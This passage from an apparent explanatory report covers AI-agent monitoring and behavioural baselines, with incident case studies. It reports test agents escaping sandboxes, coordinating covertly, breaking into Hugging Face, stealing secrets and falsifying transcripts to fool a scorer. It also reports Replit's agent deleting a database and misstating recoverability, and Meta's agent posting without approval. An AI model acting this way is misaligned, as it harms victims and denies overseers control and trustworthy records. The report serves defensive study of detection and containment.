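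The test favoured Facade because the volunteers were told to look outside their normal area, which is what the system detects. The researchers also assumed that an analyst would recognise every attacker they audited. But the test was much harder than one on the CERT data, because Facade had to find the attackers among people doing real work at a large company. Kantchelian and colleagues add that Facade uncovered several real, previously unsuspected malicious events within weeks of its introduction, though they don't say how many alerts it took.

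In one experiment, the researchers tested the effect of a history that is already faulty by adding copies of the mock attack, labelled as normal, to the training data. With four copies, analysts could still find some attack events by auditing one event in 100,000, but with 256, Facade did worse than chance. A bad refund policy in place since the first day could easily appear in the history hundreds of times.

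Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade doesn't cover AI agents, because agents and service accounts have no meetings, code reviews or managers, and how to describe them instead is an open question. Facade's main weakness is that it can't detect harmful actions that look like the person's everyday work. This matters more for agents, because an unwarranted refund looks exactly like a support agent's everyday work.

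A proper test of baselines for agents could follow Google's design. A company would mix planted misuse, such as stolen keys and unwarranted refunds, into weeks of its agents' real work, without telling the analysts which cases were planted. It would then count how many planted cases the analysts found with a fixed number of audits a day. Neither the CERT studies nor Google's test measured this. The agent benchmarks described earlier used mostly synthetic anomalies, which were far more common than real misuse is likely to be.

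Simple counts may still catch a runaway agent, though Kantchelian and colleagues object that counts find only egregious cases, after the fact. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* relays such a case from Rob Juncker, an executive at the security company Mimecast. An employee gave a research agent their own login. The agent copied the organisation's entire OneDrive file store to a cloud account and kept running after the employee had left. Security tools detected it only because the number of calls and the amount of text it processed had gone up. Juncker didn't name the company, and a vendor has reason to tell stories in which monitoring works, but the mechanism is plausible.

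### What analysts do with the alerts

Precision matters because someone has to review the alerts. At ten minutes each, the 10,000 false alerts in the opening example would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The 100 false alerts at the lower rate would take about 17 hours.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems, and interviewed 21 analysts. The analysts complained of many false alarms, but most of these were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected what it was built to detect but the behaviour was legitimate in that company. The study collected opinions rather than counting alerts, so the 99% in its title isn't a measured rate.

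When the shop recalls a lamp and refunds jump, the baseline correctly detects a change, and a more accurate baseline would raise the same alert. To interpret the alert, the analyst needs to know about the recall. This is another example of Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap.

Explaining alerts automatically is difficult. Angdembay notes that a day can score high because it is unusual for that worker, because the worker differs from the people in the training data, or because the record contains details that are hard to predict. One way to try to tell these causes apart is to look for patterns of activity inside the language model that are stronger on harmful days. Angdembay removed five such patterns, and the model became worse at predicting employees' behaviour on harmful days. But compared with a control, the removal affected the matched normal days even more. The model used these patterns,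 but they were not specific to misuse, so an analyst who took them as the reason for the alert would have been misled.

### Self-ratings in Abnormal AI's survey

Abnormal AI's November 2026 survey covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*. Abnormal AI found that 46% called themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what is normal for AI agents, yet about 72% felt better prepared for unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% gave both answers, because the two shares add up to 118%.

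The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since the 72% of respondents may have been thinking of predictable scripts rather than agents. Their answer also only compares software with people, so it could be true of a team that catches only 20% of unusual behaviour by software and 10% by people.

However, Patricia Titus, Abnormal AI's own field security chief, told IT Brew that she thinks current detection tools lean towards human behaviour. The Exabeam executive who wrote for TechRadar thinks that companies have mature behavioural analysis for people and comparatively little for agents. If the respondents had agents in mind when they gave the 72%, they were more optimistic than these two executives, whose companies sell the tools.

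Respondents may also have been considering whether they had a programme rather than whether it worked. In the same survey, 87% said behavioural baselining was mostly or comprehensively in operation, although only about half maintained baselines for agents. Help Net Security reports that respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to doing more.

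None of these answers is a detection rate, because a security team doesn't know how much misuse it missed. Suppose two companies each have 10 cases, and one finds eight while the other finds one. The second team sees fewer incidents and may well rate itself higher. Only a test with known cases, like Google's, can show which team detects more. Abnormal AI is also a vendor, so it benefits from a result that makes agent baselines look both necessary and unsolved.

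### Baselines as one signal among several

Defenders of baselines reply that a company shouldn't rely on a baseline alone. At Google, Facade is one of many detection systems, and the company uses other defences against misuse that looks like everyday work. The reply is good in principle, because even a weak signal can be valuable when combined with others.

In the opening example, a harmful session is 90 times as likely to raise an alert as a harmless one (90% divided by 1%). An alert therefore multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by 90, from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100. If a second, independent signal with the same rates also raises an alert, the odds rise by another factor of 90, to about 1 in 12.

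Independence means here that a harmless session that has set off the first signal is no more likely than any other harmless session to set off the second. This often fails. Say the shop monitors the number of refunds and the number of outgoing emails. A product recall raises both, so the two signals give false alarms together. The table shows what this does to the million sessions:

| When the company investigates | Harmful sessions flagged, of 10 | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
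|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Both signals, independent | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Both signals, which share 10% of their false alarms | 8.1 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Both signals, which share 30% of their false alarms | 8.1 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Either signal, independent | 9.9 | 19,900 | 0.05% |

If 30% of the first signal's false alarms also set off the second, precision improves about threefold rather than 80-fold. Adding a third count that also rises in a recall would help even less. The shop would gain more from a signal with a different source, such as the warehouse's record of returned lamps, because customers send lamps back in a genuine recall but not after a run of unwarranted refunds.

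Requiring both signals misses few additional harmful sessions here because each signal catches 90% of them. The loss is much greater when the detectors are weak. Two independent detectors that each found a quarter of the insiders, about Facade's rate, would both flag only one insider in 16. In such cases, adding up the scores is better because one very strong signal or several moderate ones can then raise an alert.

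Some evidence suggests that combining signals helps. On the CERT data, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* reports an F1 score per employee of 0.675 for its full system and 0.500 for emails alone, although emails alone gave higher precision per day. NoDoze, a system Wajih Ul Hassan and colleagues presented in 2019, rescored alerts by how unusual the chain of events around each one was. The researchers estimated that it would remove 84% of the false alarms among 364 alerts at a research laboratory of the electronics company NEC.

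Facade uses information about other employees in a similar way. When several people with similar colleagues open similar resources at about the same time, there is usually a business reason, so Facade drops the alerts. For requests to internal websites and services, this cut the false-positive rate at which it found the first attacks by a factor of more than 20. Kantchelian and colleagues assume that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. That assumption is reasonable for employees but not for the shop's 20 agents, which share a model and instructions. A single bad update could make all of them issue unwarranted refunds on the same day, and a similar filter would discard the alerts because the agents had all acted alike.

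Another way to collect more evidence is to wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting is riskier with agents, since each of the shop's agents takes 50 more actions in ten minutes. The shop could hold back the agent's refunds in the meantime and let it keep answering customers.

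A language model that reads the flagged sessions is a faster second signal. At the price Xu paid for mostly short sessions, reading 10,000 of them would cost about two dollars. Suppose this model flags 94% of harmful sessions and 10% of harmless ones, about as well as the better monitors did in the tests by Pramod and colleagues. Checking the 10,009 alerts from the opening example would leave about 8 true and 1,000 false ones, still too many for most teams. Checking the 109 alerts from the baseline with the lower false-positive rate would leave about 8 true and 10 false ones. This again assumes that the two signals are independent, which is doubtful because a customer's odd but legitimate request could easily look suspicious to both the baseline and the language model.

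## What did monitoring catch and miss in real incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is probably the best documented incident involving AI agents, because both companies published detailed accounts and OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records. Monitoring raised alarms at both companies. The first alarm at OpenAI came two weeks before the break-in, but the staff who investigated it let the agents continue.

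### The break-in as Hugging Face saw it

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. They were supposed to stay in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents got out and took over an environment that another company's customer had left open to the internet. They used it as a base to enter the system that Hugging Face uses to process datasets, then moved into its internal network.

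Hugging Face collects security data from across its platform and uses a language model to separate important signals from daily noise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found the intrusion by correlating several of these signals. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the IT firm noze's summary of Hugging Face's later report, adds that several layers of monitoring produced signals during the attack. But nobody raised the severity of the alerts as they should have, or connected the signals while most of the damage was happening.

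Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from early Thursday 9 July to the afternoon of Monday 13 July. The agents took about 4,900 of these in the first two days, when they were mostly preparing. They first got secret data out of a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday. They took about 7,700 actions that day and 3,900 on Sunday, so two thirds of the activity fell on the weekend. The last action came at 14:14 on Monday, nearly 58 hours after they first got data out. The security team had already cut off access by then.

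On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. The change implies that alerts took longer that weekend.

The pace of the attack explains only part of the delay. Saturday's actions averaged about 320 an hour, and the reviewer in the earlier example could read 360. One reviewer at a time could therefore have kept up with the average rate if somebody had already separated the agents' actions from everything else on the platform, which was the hard part. The agents also encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after decoding the traffic.

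Hugging Face had language models read the whole record, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safety filters couldn't tell an investigator who submits attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to a model it could run on its own machines. A company that plans to investigate this way should probably test its model on attack commands beforehand.

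Hugging Face also had more evidence than most victims do. According to the summary in Schneier, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside environment they had used as a base, then matched these against its platform logs. It still needed the platform logs to assess the damage. Network traffic records, for example, showed that the agents had not copied an internal database in bulk. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets related to ExploitGym and a similar test.

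### The alarms at OpenAI

OpenAI's August report on the incident traces the agents' misbehaviour to an internal store from which they could install software packages. In May, agents began leaving notes for each other there, asking for files they needed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw one agent using the store as a message board, and also using some internet access that OpenAI had forbidden.

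On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store to leave each other messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

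The second alarm came on 5 July, after the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. This time responders discovered that the agents had administrator-level control. They took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store with tighter restrictions. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and just after midnight agents reached the internet again by a new route. The leaders of the incident response had not yet understood how much the agents were communicating.

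Detection worked in June, but the responders then made the wrong decision. The tool had flagged the right activity about a day after the agents took control, and responders had connected it to the right run. They had an innocent explanation, since an agent taking a hacking test might well scan a network. The alert must have looked like one more of the benign triggers that security analysts complain about. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, reporting that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight".

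No alarm at OpenAI revealed the break-in while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI system had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

The third alarm followed at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual account-related requests inside OpenAI. Agents were attacking the company's own systems, which OpenAI considers separate from the break-in. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, took control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool.

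The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved on an outside account. They alerted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and found the same account during its own investigation. The two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident only by comparing these details. This was nine days after the agents first got data out of Hugging Face and a week after Hugging Face shut them out.

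### The monitoring that wasn't running

OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors that could have read what the agents were planning. These monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and its tool calls. But OpenAI had applied them mainly to employees' use of coding agents, and much less to research work such as training runs and tests.

OpenAI left out other safeguards on purpose. To measure its models' full hacking ability, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The tests also ran without the automatic reviewer that customers can use to check an agent's riskier actions, and without the instructions that steer OpenAI's commercial agents away from harmful ones. As a result, the agents best at breaking into systems had fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer's coding agent.

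A test like this has to run without filters that would stop the agent from attacking the test software. It can still have a monitor that only reads and raises alerts, because that wouldn't affect the agent's score. Monitoring is harder here than in an office because every agent in the test is supposed to write attacks, so the monitor has to determine whether each target belongs to the test.

OpenAI now runs chain-of-thought monitoring across training and tests of its most advanced models. It says this system, had it been in place, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on some of the recorded runs and reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

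Both claims are plausible, because the agents hid little in their reasoning. One agent that came across the message board wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But OpenAI developed its current monitoring after studying this incident, so it's unsurprising that the monitoring recognises it, and no outsider has checked the result. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate. If a test launches 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, the security team gets 200 false alerts.

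An earlier alert might not have changed much. It would have arrived around 9 July, two days after staff had decided to resume the tests despite knowing that agents had taken over the package store. OpenAI seems to recognise this problem, since it now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In June, responders could let a run continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. This change may matter more than the better monitor.

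### Coordination among the agents

OpenAI invited three researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

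The tests had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board. Many of those that did were supposed to exploit a flaw that couldn't be exploited. They looked for a way to cheat, found the board and stayed. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all work assignments during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

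The agents also divided the attack among themselves. One found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board, and others used them. The same agent later discovered how to make a Hugging Face server disclose data. Another agent repeated this and posted instructions, and hundreds then stopped other work to try it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

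A monitor that reads one run at a time could probably still have raised an alarm, since many of the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But it would have missed the scale of the attack. A responder who reads that one agent has tried a stolen password may treat it as a quirk of that run, which is roughly what happened in June. A report that seven hundred agents were attacking the same company would have been much harder to dismiss.

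Looking for unusual behavior by comparing agents with others on the board would have worked badly. Once nine in ten of them had joined the attack, the agents that stayed out were the unusual ones. A monitor would have had to compare the agents on the board with the tens of thousands that never found it.

Someone could notice that something was wrong with the package store without reading the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found about 20 million entries in the part of the store that held the main board. Of these, 1.2 million belonged to messages and files, and the researchers judged that less than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. Comparing the number of new entries per day with counts from before the spring, when agents started to misuse the store, could have exposed this. A rule set in advance, such as accepting only requests for packages that exist, would have been safer.

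Hugging Face and the outside researchers also came to different conclusions about what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face inferred from the actions it recovered that the agents had come to steal the solutions to the test. This was reasonable because the datasets the agents took contained such solutions, and OpenAI describes the purpose similarly. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, think most were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents already believed their tasks had no solution to steal.

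### How far the records can be trusted

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, which recorded their reasoning, actions and results, and to fail them if the transcripts showed cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, but many agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they believed it had, and some found a way to do it.

Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (just over 7%). In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious trials like this one. They can't rule out that they missed subtler ones, and the model they used to search for falsified results overlooked some cases. Agents also tried to alter the record of their earlier actions, but the researchers saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July.

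OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, which OpenAI supplied. Both could be accurate if the monitors read a different record from the transcripts, but OpenAI's report doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the researchers hadn't seen that report when they published their own.

Having the scaffolding write the log instead of the agent, as recommended earlier, didn't stop these falsifications. The agents had tampered with the system that ran their commands, so the log accurately recorded a false result. Chained fingerprints wouldn't have helped either, because they only protect an entry after it's written. To catch this kind of falsification, a company has to compare the log with a record from a system the agent doesn't control, as Hugging Face did when it matched the agents'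 logs against its own.

The researchers had much better access than outsiders usually get, but it was still limited. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, agreed the list of questions and could remove confidential information from the report. Their remit didn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response were. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by the report's conclusions.

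The researchers estimate that their material contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. However, many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. When an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, the model's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers noticed no lies, but they aren't confident that they would have.

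The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, because they come mainly from simple searches of the data. The account of who coordinated whom, and why, depends more on how the model interpreted the data and could contain undetected errors.

### Breaches that came to light months later

The intrusion at Services Australia described earlier, behind a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August but did not tell the agency until September, 84 days after the intrusion. OpenAI was reviewing millions of past runs that summer and may have found the intrusion that way.

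Anthropic disclosed similar cases on 30 July. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the news agency Anadolu reported that three Claude models had broken into three real organisations. The cybersecurity tests were misconfigured, so the models could reach outside systems. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The earliest case dated from April, at least three months before the disclosure.

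The announcement came nine days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the other company to search its own records.

### Stolen tokens, a deleted database and bad advice

Software accounts can cause the same trouble without an AI agent. Salesloft's Drift, a chat assistant for company websites, connects to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, according to Google's security researchers, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export data from those accounts. The researchers knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Salesloft and Salesforce withdrew all the tokens on 20 August.

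Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published its own timeline. The thieves entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and copied the text of its support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. Cloudflare heard about it from the two vendors on 23 August, three days after the tokens had stopped working.

A baseline of normal behavior should work well for an integration like this one, since a bulk export from an unfamiliar address is unusual for a chat assistant. At Okta, which manages logins for other companies, a declared rule was enough. Its Salesforce account accepted connections only from listed addresses, so the thieves failed when they tried to use a Drift token.

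In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent repeatedly to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin noticed the loss himself and questioned the agent, which admitted the deletion but told him that the data couldn't be restored, though he was able to restore it. The deletion happened too quickly for an alert to stop it, so only a check beforehand or a backup could limit the damage.

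A case at Meta shows how little an agent's log can contain. The Information, a technology news site, reported that in March 2026 an engineer asked an AI agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed its advice, which made company and user data accessible for about two hours to employees who had no right to see it. Meta said no user data had been mishandled.

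The agent's only action was a forum post, and a person then exposed the data using their own permissions. A monitor on the agent could have flagged the unapproved post but not the exposed data. Detecting the exposure would have required a monitor on the data, such as a rule about who may have access, or a system like Google's that flags when employees open things their colleagues don't.

### Comparing the cases

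The table counts time from when harm or unauthorised access began, leaving out earlier preparation. This choice makes a big difference for the Drift tokens, because investigators later found that intruders had been in Salesloft's code repository since March 2025, five months before the thefts.

| Case | What was visible | What raised the alarm | First act to detection | First act to containment |
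|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in, at Hugging Face | Signals from several security tools | Correlation of these signals | About 2 days | 58 hours |
| Package store, at OpenAI | Network scanning, then a crash | Monitoring tool | About a day | About 9 days |
| Break-in, at OpenAI | The agents' reasoning and actions, in records that no monitor was checking | An alert about other activity, then matching credentials | 9 days | 58 hours, by Hugging Face |
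| Australian portal | – | A notice from OpenAI | 84 days for the agency, 6 to 11 weeks for OpenAI | – |
| Anthropic's tests | – | – | At most 3 to 4 months | – |
| Drift tokens | Exports by a known integration | For Cloudflare, a notice from the vendors | 11 days at Cloudflare | 12 days for all customers, 8 at Cloudflare |
| Replit | A missing database | The user | – | Too late to prevent the deletion |
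| Meta | Data open to the wrong employees | – | Within about 2 hours | About 2 hours |

(Dashes mark details that these accounts leave open. The time for Anthropic's tests runs to the public disclosure, so Anthropic itself must have known earlier.)

People often first learned of a problem from outsiders or from the damage itself. Services Australia and Cloudflare heard from another company, Lemkin found his data gone, and OpenAI understood how far its agents had got into the package store only after the store crashed. OpenAI's network-scanning alert is the clearest case of software flagging misconduct early, but it didn't lead anyone to stop the agents.

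Behavioural baselines contributed to at most a few of these detections. Hugging Face describes its system as anomaly detection, which implies some model of normal activity. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned "unusual" requests, so a baseline may have produced it. The June alert didn't need one, because a fixed rule can recognise network scanning. This is weak evidence of how well baselines work, since some of the victims may not have had one for the accounts involved, and even a good one produces mostly false alerts when harm is rare.

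Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists warning signs drawn from the case: many actions in parallel, frequent repetition, routes that a human intruder wouldn't take, and invented details in logs. These signs may help to tell an AI intruder from a human one. They are less useful for spotting a rogue agent among a company's own agents, because those also work in parallel and repeat themselves. The list also dates from 27 July, a month before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their findings.

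The time from alarm to containment varied as much as the time to detection. At Hugging Face, most of the 58 hours passed before anyone recognised the attack, so better detection would have helped most. At OpenAI, about eight days passed between the first alert and the shutdown of the package store, a delay that a more accurate detector would not have shortened.

### Why disclosed incidents are a biased sample

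Companies can disclose only incidents that someone has noticed, and they rarely announce attacks that failed, so published cases leave out all the undetected incidents and most of those stopped within minutes. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, companies stop 60 within minutes and don't disclose them, never notice 30, and publish the other 10, which took an average of two weeks to detect. Someone who saw only the published cases would conclude that detection takes two weeks, even though companies caught most of the incidents within minutes and never noticed almost a third.

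Companies that keep good records are also likely to look worse than those that don't. OpenAI could search millions of past runs because it had stored them, and a company without such records would have found nothing to report. Each disclosure also prompts people to look for similar cases, so discoveries come in clusters. The number of incidents reported in the summer of 2026 may partly reflect how hard people were looking.

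The kinds of incident are also unrepresentative. The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases came from hacking tests, in which agents were able to attack software and had been told to. A customer service agent is unlikely to break into another company and much more likely to issue refunds that customers aren't owed. Such errors rarely make the news, and the company may never recognise them as incidents.

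Accounts of incidents leave out the false alarms. Hugging Face's system sorted through daily noise before it caught the break-in, and OpenAI's responders presumably dismissed many other alerts in June that really were harmless. Without counts of false alarms, nobody can tell from these cases how precise the monitoring was, or whether a team that stopped its agents at every such alert could have got any work done.

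## How can an agent be stopped before the damage is done?

What a runaway agent costs depends mainly on how fast it does harm and how long it keeps going:

loss ≈ rate of harm × (detection time + response time)

Suppose that every hour, one of the shop's agents issues 60 improper refunds of 95 euros each, a total of 5,700 euros. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reports on an October 2026 survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix. They said they needed about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. In those 15 hours, the agent would pay out 85,500 euros.

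The 15 hours is only a rough guide. Trellix sells security software, and the respondents estimated their own times. The survey also covered every kind of incident involving trusted people or systems, and AI or other autonomous systems accounted for only 28% of these on average. The eight hours probably include investigation and repairs, which the shop can leave until after it has stopped the agent. The table shows how much difference that would make:

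| What the shop does | How long the refunds continue | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Detects them after 7 hours, stops the agent 8 hours later | 15 hours | 85,500 euros |
| Detects them after 7 hours, pauses the agent within 5 minutes | 7 hours 5 minutes | 40,375 euros |
| Detects them after 10 minutes, pauses the agent within 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 1,425 euros |
| Detects nothing, but caps the agent's large refunds at 2,000 euros a day | 21 minutes a day | 1,995 euros a day |

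The relation doesn't fit harm that happens all at once, as when Replit's agent deleted a database. A company has to hold such actions back or be able to reverse them.

### Caps

A cap limits the loss even if nobody notices a problem. Each of the shop's agents normally issues about 14,400 euros of refunds a day, so a 2,000-euro cap on all refunds would stop ordinary work early each day. The cap in the table therefore counts only refunds of more than 90 euros. In the earlier example, an agent issues about 12 of these a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and they total roughly 1,140 euros. Under those assumptions, legitimate refunds would push one of the 20 agents over the cap about once a week, and an employee would have to handle the rest of that agent's large refunds that day.

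Slow harm can stay below a daily cap indefinitely. The faulty policy that causes five improper refunds a day costs 475 euros daily, and after 180 days it would have cost 85,500 euros, as much as the fast run. The fast run also starts again every midnight, when the monitor resets the total, so reaching the cap should alert somebody as well as block refunds.

A cap for each agent doesn't limit the total very well either, because 20 agents could lose 40,000 euros a day between them. The shop could add a joint cap of perhaps 28,000 euros. That cap can be fairly close to the normal total for large refunds, about 22,800 euros, because one agent's busy day tends to cancel out another's quiet one.

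US stockbrokers have long had to set limits of this kind. FINRA, the body that supervises them, lists mistakes they make in its guide *Market Access Rule*. Some set limits too high for their business, leave out certain types of order, or rely on separate systems without adding up the totals. Others raise a limit for the day and don't make sure it returns to its old value. The shop would make this last mistake if a manager raised the cap for a product recall and forgot to lower it again. An increase that expires automatically would avoid the problem.

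### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars through unintended automated trades. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth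 server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Between 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that named the error, "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight had never connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its unwanted positions reached about 6.65 billion dollars, growing by an average of 2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have stopped the orders within about a second.

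The tool staff were watching raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. Its figures also fell behind and became less reliable during heavy trading, when Knight most needed them.

While technicians looked for the fault, the router kept trading, at an average cost of about 10 million dollars a minute. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. If they had disconnected the router first, the same mistake would not have sent more orders.

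### Controls built for automated trading

Knight was already subject to a rule that should have prevented this. The market access rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer or the firm over a preset limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like duplicates or that look like errors, judged one at a time or over a short period. The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, and every year it must review the whole system and have its chief executive certify it. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

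Exchanges also have automatic pauses, which stop trading before anyone has worked out why prices moved. In June 2010, a month after a sudden crash in share prices, the SEC approved five-minute pauses for individual stocks, and in May 2012 it approved the price bands that replaced them. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an SEC guide for investors, an exchange compares a stock's price with its average over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of a band around that average and doesn't return within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index normally halts the whole market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes it for the day.

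In Computer Weekly's *Guardian agents*, the analyst Daryl Plummer compares AI agents to the trading programs of the 2010 crash. The comparison works well for agents that spend money. A shop can put a check just before its payment system, add up refunds over short periods and keep the limits where the agent can't change them, much as a broker has to.

Automatic limits work less well for harm that can't be tracked as a number. An exchange can measure a falling price, but an agent can do serious damage by emailing one customer's address to another customer, and no running total would show it. A language model may also try to get around a block. Knight's router kept repeating a fixed procedure, but when Anthropic's agent failed to upload to an internal drive, it tried a public code-sharing site.

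Exchanges can also coordinate a pause, which companies running agents usually can't do. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* explains that when one exchange pauses a stock, every other market has to observe the pause. But an agent may use tools from five companies, and if one company halts it, the others don't have to.

### Pausing an agent and withdrawing its access

Software can pause an agent much faster than a person can, though few companies in the Salt survey could stop one automatically. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting agents, cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps in advance. The shop's agents take a step about every 12 seconds, so such a warning would come about 36 to 48 seconds early. A monitor like OpenAI's could pause the session in that time, but an employee would barely have time to open the alert.

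A pause may not reach everything the agent has started. Two common protocols, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting agents to each other, treat a cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of software for building agents and demonstrated failures, including work that continued after a cancellation or timeout and steps that ran again.

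Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why an agent's action can still go through after several stop signals have succeeded. Suppose a shop's agent submits a refund to the payment company for that night's batch. The shop then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process end. The refund still goes out, because the payment company had already accepted it and doesn't check the token again.

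The researchers propose a block at every service that can carry out an action. Each service rejects further work that depends on the withdrawn authorisation and accounts for what it accepted before the block took effect. If a service can't provide this evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and the shop should not assume that the agent has stopped. In the researchers' own simulated tests, three runs without such a block let an already scheduled action through, while both runs with one rejected it. The tests involved no real providers, and the method can't cover a service the shop has forgotten to register.

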